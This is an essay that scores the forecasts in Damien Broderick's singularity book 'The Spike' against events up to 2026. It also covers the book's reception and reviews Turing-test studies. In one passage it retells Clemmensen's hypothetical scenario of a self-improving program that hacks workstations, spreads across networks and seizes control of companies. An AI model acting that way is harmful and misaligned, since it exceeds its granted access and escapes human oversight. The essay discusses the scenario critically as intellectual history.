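# Damien Broderick's "The Spike" (1997, 2001): its singularity forecasts scored against events

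## What was "The Spike", and why did Broderick expect a singularity?

*The Spike* is Damien Broderick's popular science book about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian critic, science writer and novelist whose novels won several Ditmars, the Australian science-fiction awards. He held a doctorate in the semiotics of fiction, science and science fiction. He wrote the book in 1996, Reed Books published it in Melbourne in 1997, and a revised American edition followed in 2001. He expected the singularity between about 2030 and 2050, and renamed it "the Spike" after the shape of the curve of accelerating technological change.

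Broderick called the book the first full-length treatment of its subject. That fits with the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, which names only two book-length nonfiction treatments, Broderick's and Ray Hammond's *The World in 2030* (2007). Ray Kurzweil's much better-known *The Singularity Is Near*, which the same entry lists under further reading, came out in 2005. But the ideas in Broderick's book were mostly other people's, as he openly acknowledged. He told Locus in the interview *Damien Broderick* (2005) that he had "consolidated an enormous amount of material from the Web", and had coined "Spike" because "Singularity" seemed clunky. Much of the material came from the Extropians list, the email list of a 1990s movement that favoured radical technological improvement of human life. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (October 1997), fellow member Dan Clemmensen told newcomers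 that Broderick had taken a discussion on the list from the year before, made it much more coherent, and added material on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

### Vinge's singularity

The central idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways this could happen. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The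 first three depend largely on better hardware, and its steady improvement was Vinge's main evidence for his date.

Vinge argued that one such invention would lead to a singularity through feedback, an idea he took from the statistician I. J. Good. Good pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Vinge added that each round should take less time than the one before. He compared this change to the evolution of human intelligence. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would outpace us in a similar way. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded".

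Vinge distinguished the singularity from fast technical progress in general. He quoted a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Broderick also cared about superhuman minds, but he gave more weight to the accelerating pace of change, which he told Locus seemed to him "the absolutely significant thing about our epoch". *The Spike* therefore makes two arguments, one from the shape of a graph of accelerating change and one from machines that improve themselves, and they support each other less than the image of a spike suggests.

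### From doubling to a spike

The graph argument starts with doubling. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, it doubles ten times in fifteen years, which multiplies it by 1,024. After thirty years, it has grown by a factor of about a million.

No single technology keeps this up. Growth typically follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the technology nears its limits. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) describes a February 1995 talk in San Diego in which Vinge acknowledged this to an audience of computing professionals. Vinge also acknowledged that growth can end in collapse, as when animals breed beyond what their land can feed. But he argued that a successful field is usually "a superposition of saturating curves of the individual technologies", so when one flattens, another takes over and the total keeps rising.

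Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new technology arrives every ten years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each technology's growth flattens, but the total grows exponentially, about tenfold per decade, as long as successors keep coming. For the total to grow faster than exponentially, successors would have to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, or each raise the ceiling by a larger factor than the last. Broderick recognized that there also has to be a successor. Someone in a chip maker's laboratory is bound to take the next step, he wrote, "assuming there is one and they can find it". Vinge had already described a world in which they do not find it. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, 1993 hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and its growth would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate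 the design work.

The picture of a spike also blurs a mathematical difference that matters for any forecast with a date. In exponential growth a quantity rises at a rate proportional to its own size, dx/dt = kx. The doubling time never changes, and x is finite at every date, however far off. In hyperbolic growth the rate is proportional to the square of the size, and the solution is

x = C/(t* − t),

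which becomes infinite at the date t*. Here the doubling time shrinks. With forty years to go, x doubles in the next twenty, then in ten, then in five, and infinitely many doublings fit into the forty years.

An exponential curve and a hyperbola look much alike on a graph, but only the hyperbola goes to infinity at a specific date. An exponential doesn't bend at any particular point. Stretching the vertical axis gives the same curve shifted in time, so the place where it seems to take off depends on where the graph ends. Dating the singularity from exponential growth therefore requires something extra, such as a threshold. Vinge's threshold was hardware as powerful as a human brain.

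The self-improvement argument could in principle produce a hyperbola, because growth would increase the growth rate itself. Broderick quoted at length a similar argument by Clemmensen. Each great tool, such as the printing press, had sped up progress, and a coming one would let people produce more such tools in very rapid succession, making the curve "hyper-exponential". Clemmensen said he meant this as an analogy and "not as a rigorous or even a non-rigorous mathematical model". He also concluded that if most of the change comes in the last year before the event, nobody can sensibly date the event ten years ahead. Broderick found this persuasive, though he called Clemmensen's own date (before May 2006) "preposterous".

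Vinge's idea of the singularity did not require anything to become infinite. In a passage from the book, which Broderick (2001) posted to the list in *RE: What is the singularity?*, Vinge tells him that the idea is "really quite limited" and adds, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." A vertical asymptote is a vertical line that a curve approaches without end. Broderick did expect one, in the rate of change, and wrote that enthusiasts, himself included, were "taking the idea much farther than Vinge". An infinite rate need not mean an infinite amount. The curve x = A − √(t* − t) reaches the finite height A at t*, where its slope is infinite. But nothing physical changes at an infinite rate, so a vertical asymptote can only mark the point where the formula stops describing the world, which is close to what Vinge originally meant by "singularity".

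### Stine's curves

Broderick knew how badly extrapolating trends can go wrong, and he included an extreme example in his book. In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American engineer and science-fiction writer, scolded his fellow writers for being too conservative and told them to look at the trend curves. Broderick (1997) also posted the passage to the list, in *STINE*. In it, Stine extrapolated the top speed of manned vehicles and concluded that it would become nearly infinite by 1982, a date he worried might be too late. A vehicle close to the speed of light needs a vast amount of energy, but Stine used another curve to predict that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun generates.

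Broderick called the curves "totally bogus", lines drawn through four or five historical trajectories that had little to do with one another. He pointed out that athletes keep breaking records, yet nobody concludes that a runner will some day cover the mile in a tenth of a second.

But this diagnosis fits his own case rather well. Top speed rose from the horse to the train to the aeroplane to the rocket, as each levelled off and the next took over. Vinge and Broderick relied on the same construction, a superposition of saturating curves, for computing. The pattern in speed lasted a century and a half and then failed, because nothing took over from the rocket.

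Broderick asked whether this made the Spike a mirage too, and answered "Perhaps not". He said Stine had only been applying the principle "If this goes on", and that plenty of things were going on that would not stop before they had changed the world permanently. This defence is weak, because Stine could have written the same sentence in 1961 and it gives no reason for trusting one curve over another.

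Vinge's paper contains a better reply. Engineers use computers to design computers, and a machine as clever as the engineers would help far more, whereas a fast aeroplane is little help in designing a faster one. This gives some reason to expect computing to behave differently from transport. But the strongest form of feedback begins only when a machine reaches roughly human ability, and this argument is little help in predicting whether or when that will happen. Broderick still had to rely on the trend for the date.

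He was more candid about the question in the 2001 edition. "Maybe the curve is bogus?" he asked about computing power per dollar, and he conceded that people fit an exponential partly because it is the next simplest thing to try after a straight line. He made up a "bogosity" scale from one to ten, on which the flat earth scores ten, and gave the rising curve toward the singularity a provisional five, the same score he gave parapsychology and near-term nanotechnology.

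One of Broderick's examples in the same chapter repeats Stine's mistake on a small scale. The largest known prime number had 909,525 digits in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999. Broderick reported that the number itself had doubled, on average, every eleven seconds over that period. The arithmetic is right, but the growth looks so fast only because he measured the size of the number rather than its length. The number of digits rather more than doubled in about sixteen months. The search also pooled volunteers' computers, so some of the gain came from more people joining rather than from faster chips. Broderick nonetheless took it as evidence that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, was holding up "impressively well".

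### Reception on the Extropians list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, reviewed the book for the list in August 1997. He called it "a fine book" and "Wrong, of course", which he thought was the best anyone could hope for on this subject. He then disagreed with the book on four points, none of them about the growth curves or the dates (Yudkowsky 1997, *Review of "The Spike"*).

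Two of Yudkowsky's complaints concerned his own appearance in the book. Broderick had quoted the dramatic conclusions of a Yudkowsky essay without the technical paragraphs behind them, and was openly horrified by its proposal to tinker with children's brains. He had also quoted a couple of other sentences out of context, which made Yudkowsky sound like a socialist. Yudkowsky also disliked the book's tone of shock, which he traced to the American science writer Ed Regis and did not believe at all, given how long Broderick had been on the list. Broderick (1997), in *Re: The Spike*, admitted that he had put on the shock for general readers, and gave a radio interviewer in Perth as an example. When he told her that nanotechnology would destroy and remake the whole economy within fifty years and that machines smarter than people would augment the brain, she asked what people would be wearing in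 2050.

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was more fundamental. Broderick was "*still* trying to write about Life After Singularity in human terms", which Yudkowsky thought was a huge waste of time. He argued that everything in the book was either about the near future or none of our business yet, and that people should be working out how to reach the Singularity. He had a point about consistency. Broderick held that nobody can see past a certain date, so his chapters about what lies past it are guesswork on the book's own premises. Events can, however, show the near-future material to be wrong.

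Some reviewers outside the list were less friendly. The American novelist Norman Spinrad called the book "generally disturbing", complained that it was science fiction that had forgotten it was science fiction, and saw a "little cult" forming around Vinge. A list member signing as samantha, in *Re: Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, suggested playing up to it.

### Spike or swell

The longest-running dispute was over how the event would unfold. Clemmensen recalled that in the 1996 discussions, some members expected an abrupt change, which they called a "spike", that would probably start with a small group of people. Others expected a "swell", a slower transition involving many more people from the start.

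In May 1998 Clemmensen again used "spike" for the instantaneous version. This version, he explained, assumed that a person working with a computer could become much more intelligent without first solving the hard problems in the fields that bear on intelligence, and could then remove any remaining constraints. Anyone who thinks the hard problems have to be solved first will expect a swell instead. Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*, objected to this use of his word. He had meant it only as a "media-memorable synonym" for Vinge's singularity, a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate, and did not expect the rupture to happen overnight or even within a year. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Spike or Swell*, apologised and went back to calling his own version a "phase change".

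In February 2001, Max More, the philosopher who had led the Extropian movement, called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic" who expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". Broderick (2001), in *That swell spike*, answered that this was a matter of perspective. He had thought of the name while sketching curves that stay almost flat for thousands of years and shoot up in the last few hundred, and on that scale what people live through as a swell is a spike. He did not know whether change would run away within days or hours, as in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, because he could not tell how much "the balkiness of the world" would delay it. He hoped for a swell that people could surf.

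This is reasonable as a defence of the name, but it gives up the claim that More had doubted. Any exponential, even growth of two per cent a year, looks like a spike on a long enough time axis. More was still writing on the subject in the summer of 2025, when he published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. Broderick had written in 1998, "Like all horizons, the Spike will recede as we approach it." If so, people alive in 2040 will still see it ahead of them and will have no way to tell whether his date for it was right.

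## What did the 2001 edition change, and which forecasts can be scored?

Broderick told the Extropians list on 1 December 1996 that he was about halfway through writing *The Spike*, and the book was on sale in Australia by the following August. No American publisher took it on until the end of 1999. In *THE SPIKE in the USA by end of 2000*, Broderick (1999) promised the list a "slightly revised/updated edition" and asked for corrections. He was at first amused that a book mostly about life 25, 50 and more years away needed revising after three. But a great deal had happened since, and he planned to search his files for "the most telling latest examples".

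By January 2001 the changes had grown. Broderick told a list member that he had tried to make the opening more accessible and had updated as many technological examples as he could. The largest change was a long closing chapter summarising how and when various thinkers expected a singularity to occur. The subtitle also changed, from *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future* to *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*.

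Much of the rest was already there in 1997. Broderick (1997), in *SPIKE*, posted the first edition's whole index to the list. It has entries for Stine's curves, the "bogosity" scale, record prime numbers, Clemmensen's scenario and several pages on Yudkowsky. It has none for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the physicist Michio Kaku, the British Telecom technologist Peter Cochrane or the nanotechnology company Zyvex, so any forecasts of theirs in the 2001 edition were very probably new. (The index leaves out the footnotes, so this is not quite certain.)

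The prime numbers are a good example of the updating. A book written in 1996 could include that September's record, 378,632 digits long, but not the much larger primes of 1998 and 1999 that so impressed Broderick in the revision. An author who updates a book by looking for the most telling recent examples will tend to find the curve on course, because technologies that have since stalled make poor examples and get left out.

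In February 2000, when only the Australian edition existed, Broderick quoted a passage from the book about a human-level machine that takes charge of its own development, "doubling every eighteen months". In the 2001 edition, the wording is "every eighteen months or much faster". At the first rate, the machine would need fifteen years to improve a thousandfold, which gives people some time to react. The added words also cover a takeoff within weeks, so the sentence is harder to prove wrong. But the quotation may have come from a working draft rather than the published book. Another sentence Broderick quoted with it had Zeno's tortoise racing a hare, while the extract he posted in 1997 correctly had it racing Achilles.

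### The headline dates

Broderick dated the Spike several times between 1997 and 2001. The first date below comes from the extract of the 1997 edition that he posted to the list. The second is from his contribution to the 1998 collection *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*. The third is from "Tearing Toward the Spike" (the 2000 essay), a talk he gave in Perth in May 2000, which went online a year later. The talk is a shortened version of the new closing chapter. The last two are from the opening pages of the 2001 edition, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces.

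| Text | Date of the Spike | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 edition, extract | "mid-twenty-first century" | Broderick's |
| 1998 comment | around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020 | "a number of scientists" |
| 2000 essay | by 2030, or 2050 at the latest | Broderick's |
| 2001 edition, opening | around 2050, or maybe even 2030 | "informed if unusually adventurous scientists" |
| 2001 edition, a little further on | after 2030 and before 2100 | Broderick's |

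Only the early date visibly moved. It is 2020 in the 1998 comment and 2030 in a nearly identical sentence in the 2001 opening. This doesn't show that the revision postponed the Spike, because it is unclear whether the 1997 edition opened with 2020, 2030 or neither. An unsigned review of that edition on a University of York site, *Books* (2001), took its date to be some time in the first half of the century, which is consistent with all three possibilities.

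The outer limits of Broderick's forecasts are harder to reconcile. In Perth he gave 2050 as the latest date, which Eckersley (2001) reported in a futures magazine article, *The end of the world (as we know it)*. In the book, Broderick gave 2100 as the latest date for the curve to go "straight up". Perhaps he was dating two stages, the outbreak and the vertical part, but the forecasts still differ by half a century.

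The 2030–2050 range in the book's opening is also not Broderick's own, since he attributes it to scientists, but he adopted it in the essay, so it is fair to hold him to it.

### Routes to a Spike

The new chapter sorts the possible futures. Broderick saw three ways the Spike might not happen. A catastrophe such as nuclear war might end technical progress. Change might continue at a pace people can absorb. Or computers might reach human-level intelligence and then stall there.

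He then described six technological routes to a Spike:

- A human-level AI improves itself until it is superintelligent.
- Computers directly augment human intelligence.
- Computing and neuroscience make uploading possible, that is, copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer.
- The Internet lets individuals or small groups amplify their combined intelligence.
- Work on very small machines leads to molecular assemblers, proposed devices that build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly.
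- Genetics leads to longer lives and eventually to enhanced people.

These include all four of the ways to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed in 1993. The additions, uploading and assemblers, come largely from Moravec and Drexler.

The seventh route is a decision rather than a technology: people set out to make the singularity happen. This is where Yudkowsky came in. In the first edition he was an essayist with some alarming ideas about children's brains. By 2001 he had the Singularity Institute, a new organisation for building self-improving AI, and Broderick told the list that the chapter "concludes triumphantly" with him. (He also gave the institute a longer name, which ended in "for Outlandish Claims and Ambitious Aspirations".)

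Having several routes makes a Spike look more likely, since only one has to work, but the routes are not independent. The first four all depend on computers continuing to improve, so they would probably fail together if computing stalled. If each of the six had an illustrative 20 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. Because they are not independent, the chance would be lower than that, but how much lower can't be calculated from Broderick's list.

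The scheme helps with scoring because it separates forecasts of the steps toward a Spike from the forecast of the Spike itself. If AI reached human level on time and then stalled, the AI forecasts would be right but the Spike forecast would be wrong.

### How sure was Broderick?

In the essay, Broderick wrote that the Spike might be delayed but would almost certainly not be halted. Elsewhere in the book, though, he gave the rising curve toward it five out of ten for bogosity.

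Broderick defined bogosity as an intuitive measure of the wishful thinking, balderdash, spin-doctoring and sometimes outright chicanery in an analysis. He gave cold fusion 8.9 or 9, and evolution, quantum theory and relativity zero, "For this year, at any rate." He thought many scientists would put parapsychology in the high eights and nines and near-term nanotechnology only a little lower, but he gave both a five, meaning that he was agnostic. A five therefore expresses much less confidence than "almost certainly", though it does not mean a 50 per cent probability.

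Saying that he trusted the outcome and doubted only its timing doesn't quite reconcile the two, because he scored the supposed rise itself, all the way to human-level AI, augmented brains and superhuman minds. He also wrote in the same chapter that extending a curve into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith".

More likely, the two passages were written at different times. The index places a discussion of bogosity on pages 46 to 48 of the 1997 edition, so the agnosticism may well date from 1996, while the confident chapter is from 2000. It is unclear whether the first edition gave the same fives. If it did, Broderick became more confident between the editions and left the older doubts in place.

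### The reviewers

The first edition received few reviews. Broderick (1997), in *THE SPIKE reviewed*, complained that two of them were "venomous and patronising", including one by a former chairman of Australia's Commission for the Future. Broderick described his own published replies as somewhat sarcastic.

Science-fiction magazines reviewed the American edition, and Broderick expected more sympathy from them but did not always get it. Norman Spinrad reviewed the book in *Asimov's*, and Broderick (2001), in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, forwarded the review's opening to the list. Spinrad called the book occasionally fascinating and sometimes boring, and wrongly credited Vinge with coining Broderick's term "the Spike".

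Broderick answered Spinrad's charge of unwitting science fiction by defending one example, the idea of life forms made of information, which he had borrowed from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford had told him in person that he was quite serious about it, and Spinrad could have checked. Broderick compared the review to attacking Arthur C. Clarke's 1950s books on space travel as recycled magazine stories. The comparison is partly apt, since the magazines did feature spaceflight before it happened, but they also featured a great deal that never happened. Benford's seriousness about his idea is also not evidence that it will work.

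Tom Easton, reviewing the book in *Analog*, did not accept nanotechnology. Broderick answered that bacteria and even viruses already work at the scale proposed for nanobots and their parts, which should count as a simple existence proof. These examples show that molecular machinery is possible, but not that people can build a general-purpose version. They also don't help predict when people might build one, which a forecast has to do. Broderick thought it would look whiny to write to the magazine himself, so he asked list members to send short, reasonable and preferably amusing letters.

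*THE SPIKE*, the notice in the American book-trade magazine Publishers Weekly, was friendlier. It suggested that the book might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience, but expressed concern that the vocabulary was still too specialised for the general reader, despite Broderick's work on the opening. The York reviewer, who had read the 1997 edition, found it more persuasive for including the arguments against, and wrote that even with those, the Spike looked "inevitable, and close". The same reviewer remarked that people are always predicting that superhuman AI is just a few decades away.

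None of these reviewers checked a forecast against events, and in 2001 there was little to check.

### Scoring the forecasts

The easiest forecast in the 2001 edition to score is about prime numbers, because it gave a number of digits and a deadline. Broderick reported a chance of nearly 80 per cent that someone would find a prime with three million digits by November 2001. On 1 December 2001, he told the list that a new prime had turned up "pretty much at the outer boundary of that call" and had well over three million digits. A single success doesn't show that 80 per cent was the right probability, because the outcome would also have been consistent with 50 or 95 per cent.

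The forecast was not Broderick's either. It came from a method devised by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer nicknamed "Spike". Much of the book passes on other people's forecasts, so the scores are split into *own forecasts*, which are dates Broderick gives as his own view, and *reported forecasts*, which are dates he passes on from somebody else. He called Clemmensen's date of 2006 preposterous and British Telecom's 1996 projections "modest". Both count as reported, but his remarks show something about his own judgement.

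Each forecast then gets one of four labels:

- *Hit*: it happened by the date.
- *Late*: it happened, but after the date.
- *Missed*: the date has passed and it has not happened.
- *Open*: the date has not yet come.

Where Broderick gives a range, the last year counts as the deadline.

Broderick judged other people's forecasts in much the same way. In the 1997 edition he reviewed the futurist FM-2030's 1973 predictions and gave him credit for faxes, satellite phones and something like the Internet, but not for artificial moons to control the tides or the hope that by 1985 people would be able to postpone ageing dramatically.

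The labels don't distinguish excessive caution from accuracy. A forecaster who expects something in 2040 scores a hit if it happens in 2005, despite being wrong by 35 years. Where the gap is large, the report should mention it alongside the label.

Vagueness is a bigger problem. In 1961 Stine used curves to predict near-infinite speed by 1982, which was absurd but could be checked within 21 years. His 1986 sequel predicted that in a hundred years people everywhere would be "many, rich, and largely in control of the forces of nature", barring incredibly bad luck and poor management. Nobody can score this before 2086, and even then its defenders could argue about the word "largely" or blame poor management.

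The Spike itself has the same weakness. In his 1998 comment, Broderick borrowed three versions of the singularity from the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, and the 1997 index lists all three. In the *Transcension*, people become something more than human, which would be hard to overlook. The *Inflexion Point* is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, and people could recognise it only in retrospect. The *Prediction Horizon* is the date after which the world gets too strange to predict. Another contributor to the same collection imagined that progress becomes near-vertical and superintelligence arrives, but the future stays predictable. The contributor asked whether people should then say that the singularity did not happen or that Vinge was mistaken about its nature, and called this a purely verbal question, but the score depends on the answer.

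By "the Spike", Broderick usually meant the receding horizon (the 1997 index has an entry for "Receding Spike"), which cannot be scored. Under the stricter definition, greater-than-human intelligence that transforms the world, the essay's forecast remains open until 2050 and the book's until 2100.

One small part of the forecast can already be scored. Broderick wrote in the 1998 comment that the Singularity would not arrive "in the next few years, or even the next decade". It had not arrived by 2008, so he was right, though few people outside the Extropians list would have disagreed with him.

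## How did the dates for computing and artificial intelligence turn out?

Most of the AI dates in *The Spike* and the 2000 essay are forecasts Broderick reported from other people, who disagreed by decades. The scores below are as of December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | What was supposed to happen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Telecom | 2005 | Computers program themselves | Late |
| British Telecom | 2005 | Full voice interaction with machines | Late |
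| Clemmensen | before 1 May 2006 | A self-improving superintelligence emerges on the internet | Missed |
| Moravec | 2010 | Universal robots, able to do many different jobs | Missed |
| British Telecom | 2016 | AI emulates the human brain | Missed |
| Kurzweil | about 2019 | A cheap computer matches the brain's processing power | Missed |
| Kurzweil | about 2019 | People claim that computers have passed the Turing test | Hit |
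| Yudkowsky | 2010, outer limits 2005 and 2020 | Singularity | Missed |
| Vinge | 2023 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Missed |
| Vinge | 2030 at the latest | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | People accept that machines have minds | Open |
| Moravec | about 2039 | Robots with humanlike competence | Open |
| Kaku | 2020–2050 | Networked computers reason, understand speech and have common sense | Hit |

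None of the AI forecasts for years before 2019 came true on time, including British Telecom's, which Broderick thought modest. Software that writes working programs from a plain description reached the public in 2021, and free spoken conversation with a computer came a few years later. However, by Broderick's account, British Telecom expected self-programming computers "as early as 2005", which is an earliest date rather than a deadline, and said only that brain-like AI "might" exist by 2016.

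Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion calculations a second. A thousand-dollar graphics card in 2019 managed about 13 trillion in standard arithmetic, so his forecast was off by a factor of more than a thousand. His wider record is better. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had volunteers assess the forecasts in his 1999 book, and the results were "surprisingly good". Kurzweil's own assessment of those forecasts was very inaccurate.

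### Clemmensen, Yudkowsky and Vinge

Clemmensen's forecast was the most specific and came with a story, which Broderick reprinted. At two in the morning a student, probably at MIT, connects a decision-support program to a graphical display and a software engineering knowledge base. The student first tries using the combination to improve the program itself, and it works. The better version improves the operating system and then a hacking program, which takes over the dormitory's workstations. At about four it starts on the campus network, and by six it is running on the whole Web. By the end of the trading day the student controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

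Clemmensen defined "intelligence" very narrowly, as the ability to design and build better hardware and software. A person and a program together would have more of it than a person alone, which would be enough to start the feedback Good had described. The economist Robin Hanson called the idea "wishful thinking", since computers had been joining the internet for years without a conspicuous takeoff. Other critics pointed to the firewalls that protect individual systems. Broderick answered that the right mix might still come together someday, "perhaps tomorrow".

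Hanson's objection looks much stronger now than it did at the time, because billions more devices have gone online and the internet still hasn't taken off by itself. It was inconclusive then because, if takeoff needs a critical mass, little has to happen before the network reaches it, and Clemmensen himself expected most of the change in the final year.

Yudkowsky's row is a little unfair to him. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999), he set 2010 as the target for a project, with 2005 "being preferable", and wrote that it was "not the most likely date". He feared nanotechnological weapons and wanted a self-improving AI to arrive before them. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on delaying until 2020. The project missed its target, but because he chose the date to get ahead of the weapons, it is weak evidence of when he expected to finish.

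In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, but in the body he predicts its creation within that time. He then gives calendar dates, because AI enthusiasts had been promising things "in thirty years" for thirty years, and says he would be surprised if it were created before 2005 or after 2030. Broderick turned this into "perhaps 2025 or 2030", which leaves out the early end of the range. He also repeated Vinge's joke about the "2014 Club", whose members expected the singularity on 13 May 2014.

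Nobody had created a generally superhuman intelligence by 2023, so the thirty-year version of Vinge's forecast was wrong. He chose the 2030 limit more carefully, and that date is still three or four years away.

### Record primes and the claim of acceleration

Broderick used the forecast of a three-million-digit prime "by November 2001" to support a claim about the whole trend in computing. Greg Jones first calculated the forecast in December 1999 and refined it late in 2000, and the book appeared in February 2001. On 14 November 2001, Michael Cameron, a volunteer in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, found a prime with 4,053,946 digits (GIMPS 2001). Jones joked on the Extropians list that people could now argue about the meaning of "by". The forecast is a hit if the deadline was the end of the month.

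The forecast did not need any acceleration to come true. The mathematician Chris Caldwell, in *The Largest Known prime by Year*, lists a record of 79 digits in 1951 and one of 2,098,960 digits in 1999. The average growth factor over those 48 years is

(2,098,960 / 79)^(1/48) ≈ 1.24,

or about 24 per cent a year. Continuing from the 1999 record at the same rate gives three million digits in early 2001, some months before Jones's deadline.

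Broderick went further and wrote that the trend was "not slowing, then, but in fact speeding up". When the new prime turned out to have four million digits, he wondered on the list whether growth was "even faster than exponential now". At the old rate, the record would have reached about 460 million digits by October 2024. That month GIMPS (2024) announced a prime of 41,024,320 digits, about an eleventh as many. PrimePages' *The Largest Known Primes* (1994), which is kept up to date, still listed it as the record on 19 July 2026. Growth since 1999 has averaged about 12 per cent a year, half the earlier rate.

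This does not mean that computers have improved only half as fast. *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians’ Mind*, in Scientific American, points out that larger primes lie further apart, so each record is harder to find than the last. As a rough rule, doubling the length of the record takes eight times as much computing, because each test takes about four times as long and there are about twice as many candidates to test. The record doubled in length every 3.3 years up to 1999 and every 5.9 years afterwards. By this rule, the computing behind it doubled about every 13 months in the first period and about every two years in the second. Growth in the second period was still exponential and quite fast, but slower than in the first.

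Broderick saw acceleration because he was looking at a short period of unusually fast growth. Between September 1996 and June 1999, just after the volunteer search had started, the number of digits in the largest known prime grew by about 86 per cent a year. If he had looked at the late 1980s instead, he would have seen almost no growth, since the 1989 record was only 37 digits longer than the 1985 one. Caldwell also used to publish predictions, but his last one was "way off" and he has given them up.

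### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should question a person and a machine in writing and try to tell which is which. He expected machines to fool about 30 per cent of judges by 2000. For 2019, Kurzweil forecast only that people would be claiming that machines had passed the test, and they were. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but few experts agreed.

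*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided better evidence. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. With instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the real people, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen 56 per cent of the time, not significantly different from an even split. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent and GPT-4o, which did not have the persona instructions, scored 21 per cent, so the test partly measures how well a machine acts like a person.

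*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the machine. In 36 completed games, the judges made 17 correct identifications and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three. That is what guessing would produce, and the model met the criterion the researchers had registered beforehand. But 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had a modest ability to spot the machine.

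Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that none of the claimed passes followed Turing's instructions precisely, and they call claims of a pass "premature". When they followed the rules of his three-player game as closely as they could, only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Their experiment used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it is better evidence about the rules than about what current models can do, but it does show that a five-minute chat is an easier test than the one Turing described. Even the easier test was passed only about 25 years after the date he predicted.

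### Broderick's run-up, and the route AI took

Broderick himself forecast in the 2000 essay that a visible run-up to the Spike would begin within 10 or 20 years, or by 2020 at the latest.

Few signs of a run-up to the singularity were visible by 2010. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting large numbers of internal weights to fit examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent text on almost any subject. Much of the public noticed only when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The forecast counts as a hit, though a fairly easy one, because a believer could have called the smartphone a run-up too.

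The evidence since then is much stronger. In September 2026, Mackenzie's *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* reported that AI had overtaken a new human record on the gaps between prime numbers. Two months later, Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes that had been open for 167 years, as International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026) reported. Broderick had treated the search for huge primes as a sign of progress in computing. That search slowed down, while computers became far better at proving results about primes, which he had not used as a measure.

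AI advanced by a different route from the one Broderick's more excited sources expected. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI, a program written to redesign itself until it exceeds human intelligence, would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding". He denied that it was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Today's large language models are much closer to what he rejected. Their basic training method is simple (predict the next piece of text, and adjust the weights when the prediction is wrong), and developers repeat it over enormous amounts of text on thousands of chips. This takes a lot of clever engineering, but nobody writes the model's knowledge or reasoning by hand.

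Clemmensen's student relied on a knowledge base, for which he suggested CYC, an encyclopedia of common sense that Douglas Lenat and his helpers were entering by hand. Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, also by Lenat. The current models were not developed from either system.

Broderick was right to doubt that a network would come alive by itself. He wrote that the world telephone system would never do so on reaching some critical density, but that AI programs on very fast machines might. The internet has contributed to AI mainly by supplying text for training.

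Vinge did less well here. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. So far, machines have improved much faster than the people using them. But he also imagined researchers surprised by their first success, and their excuse, "We were just tweaking some parameters", is an excellent description of training a neural network.

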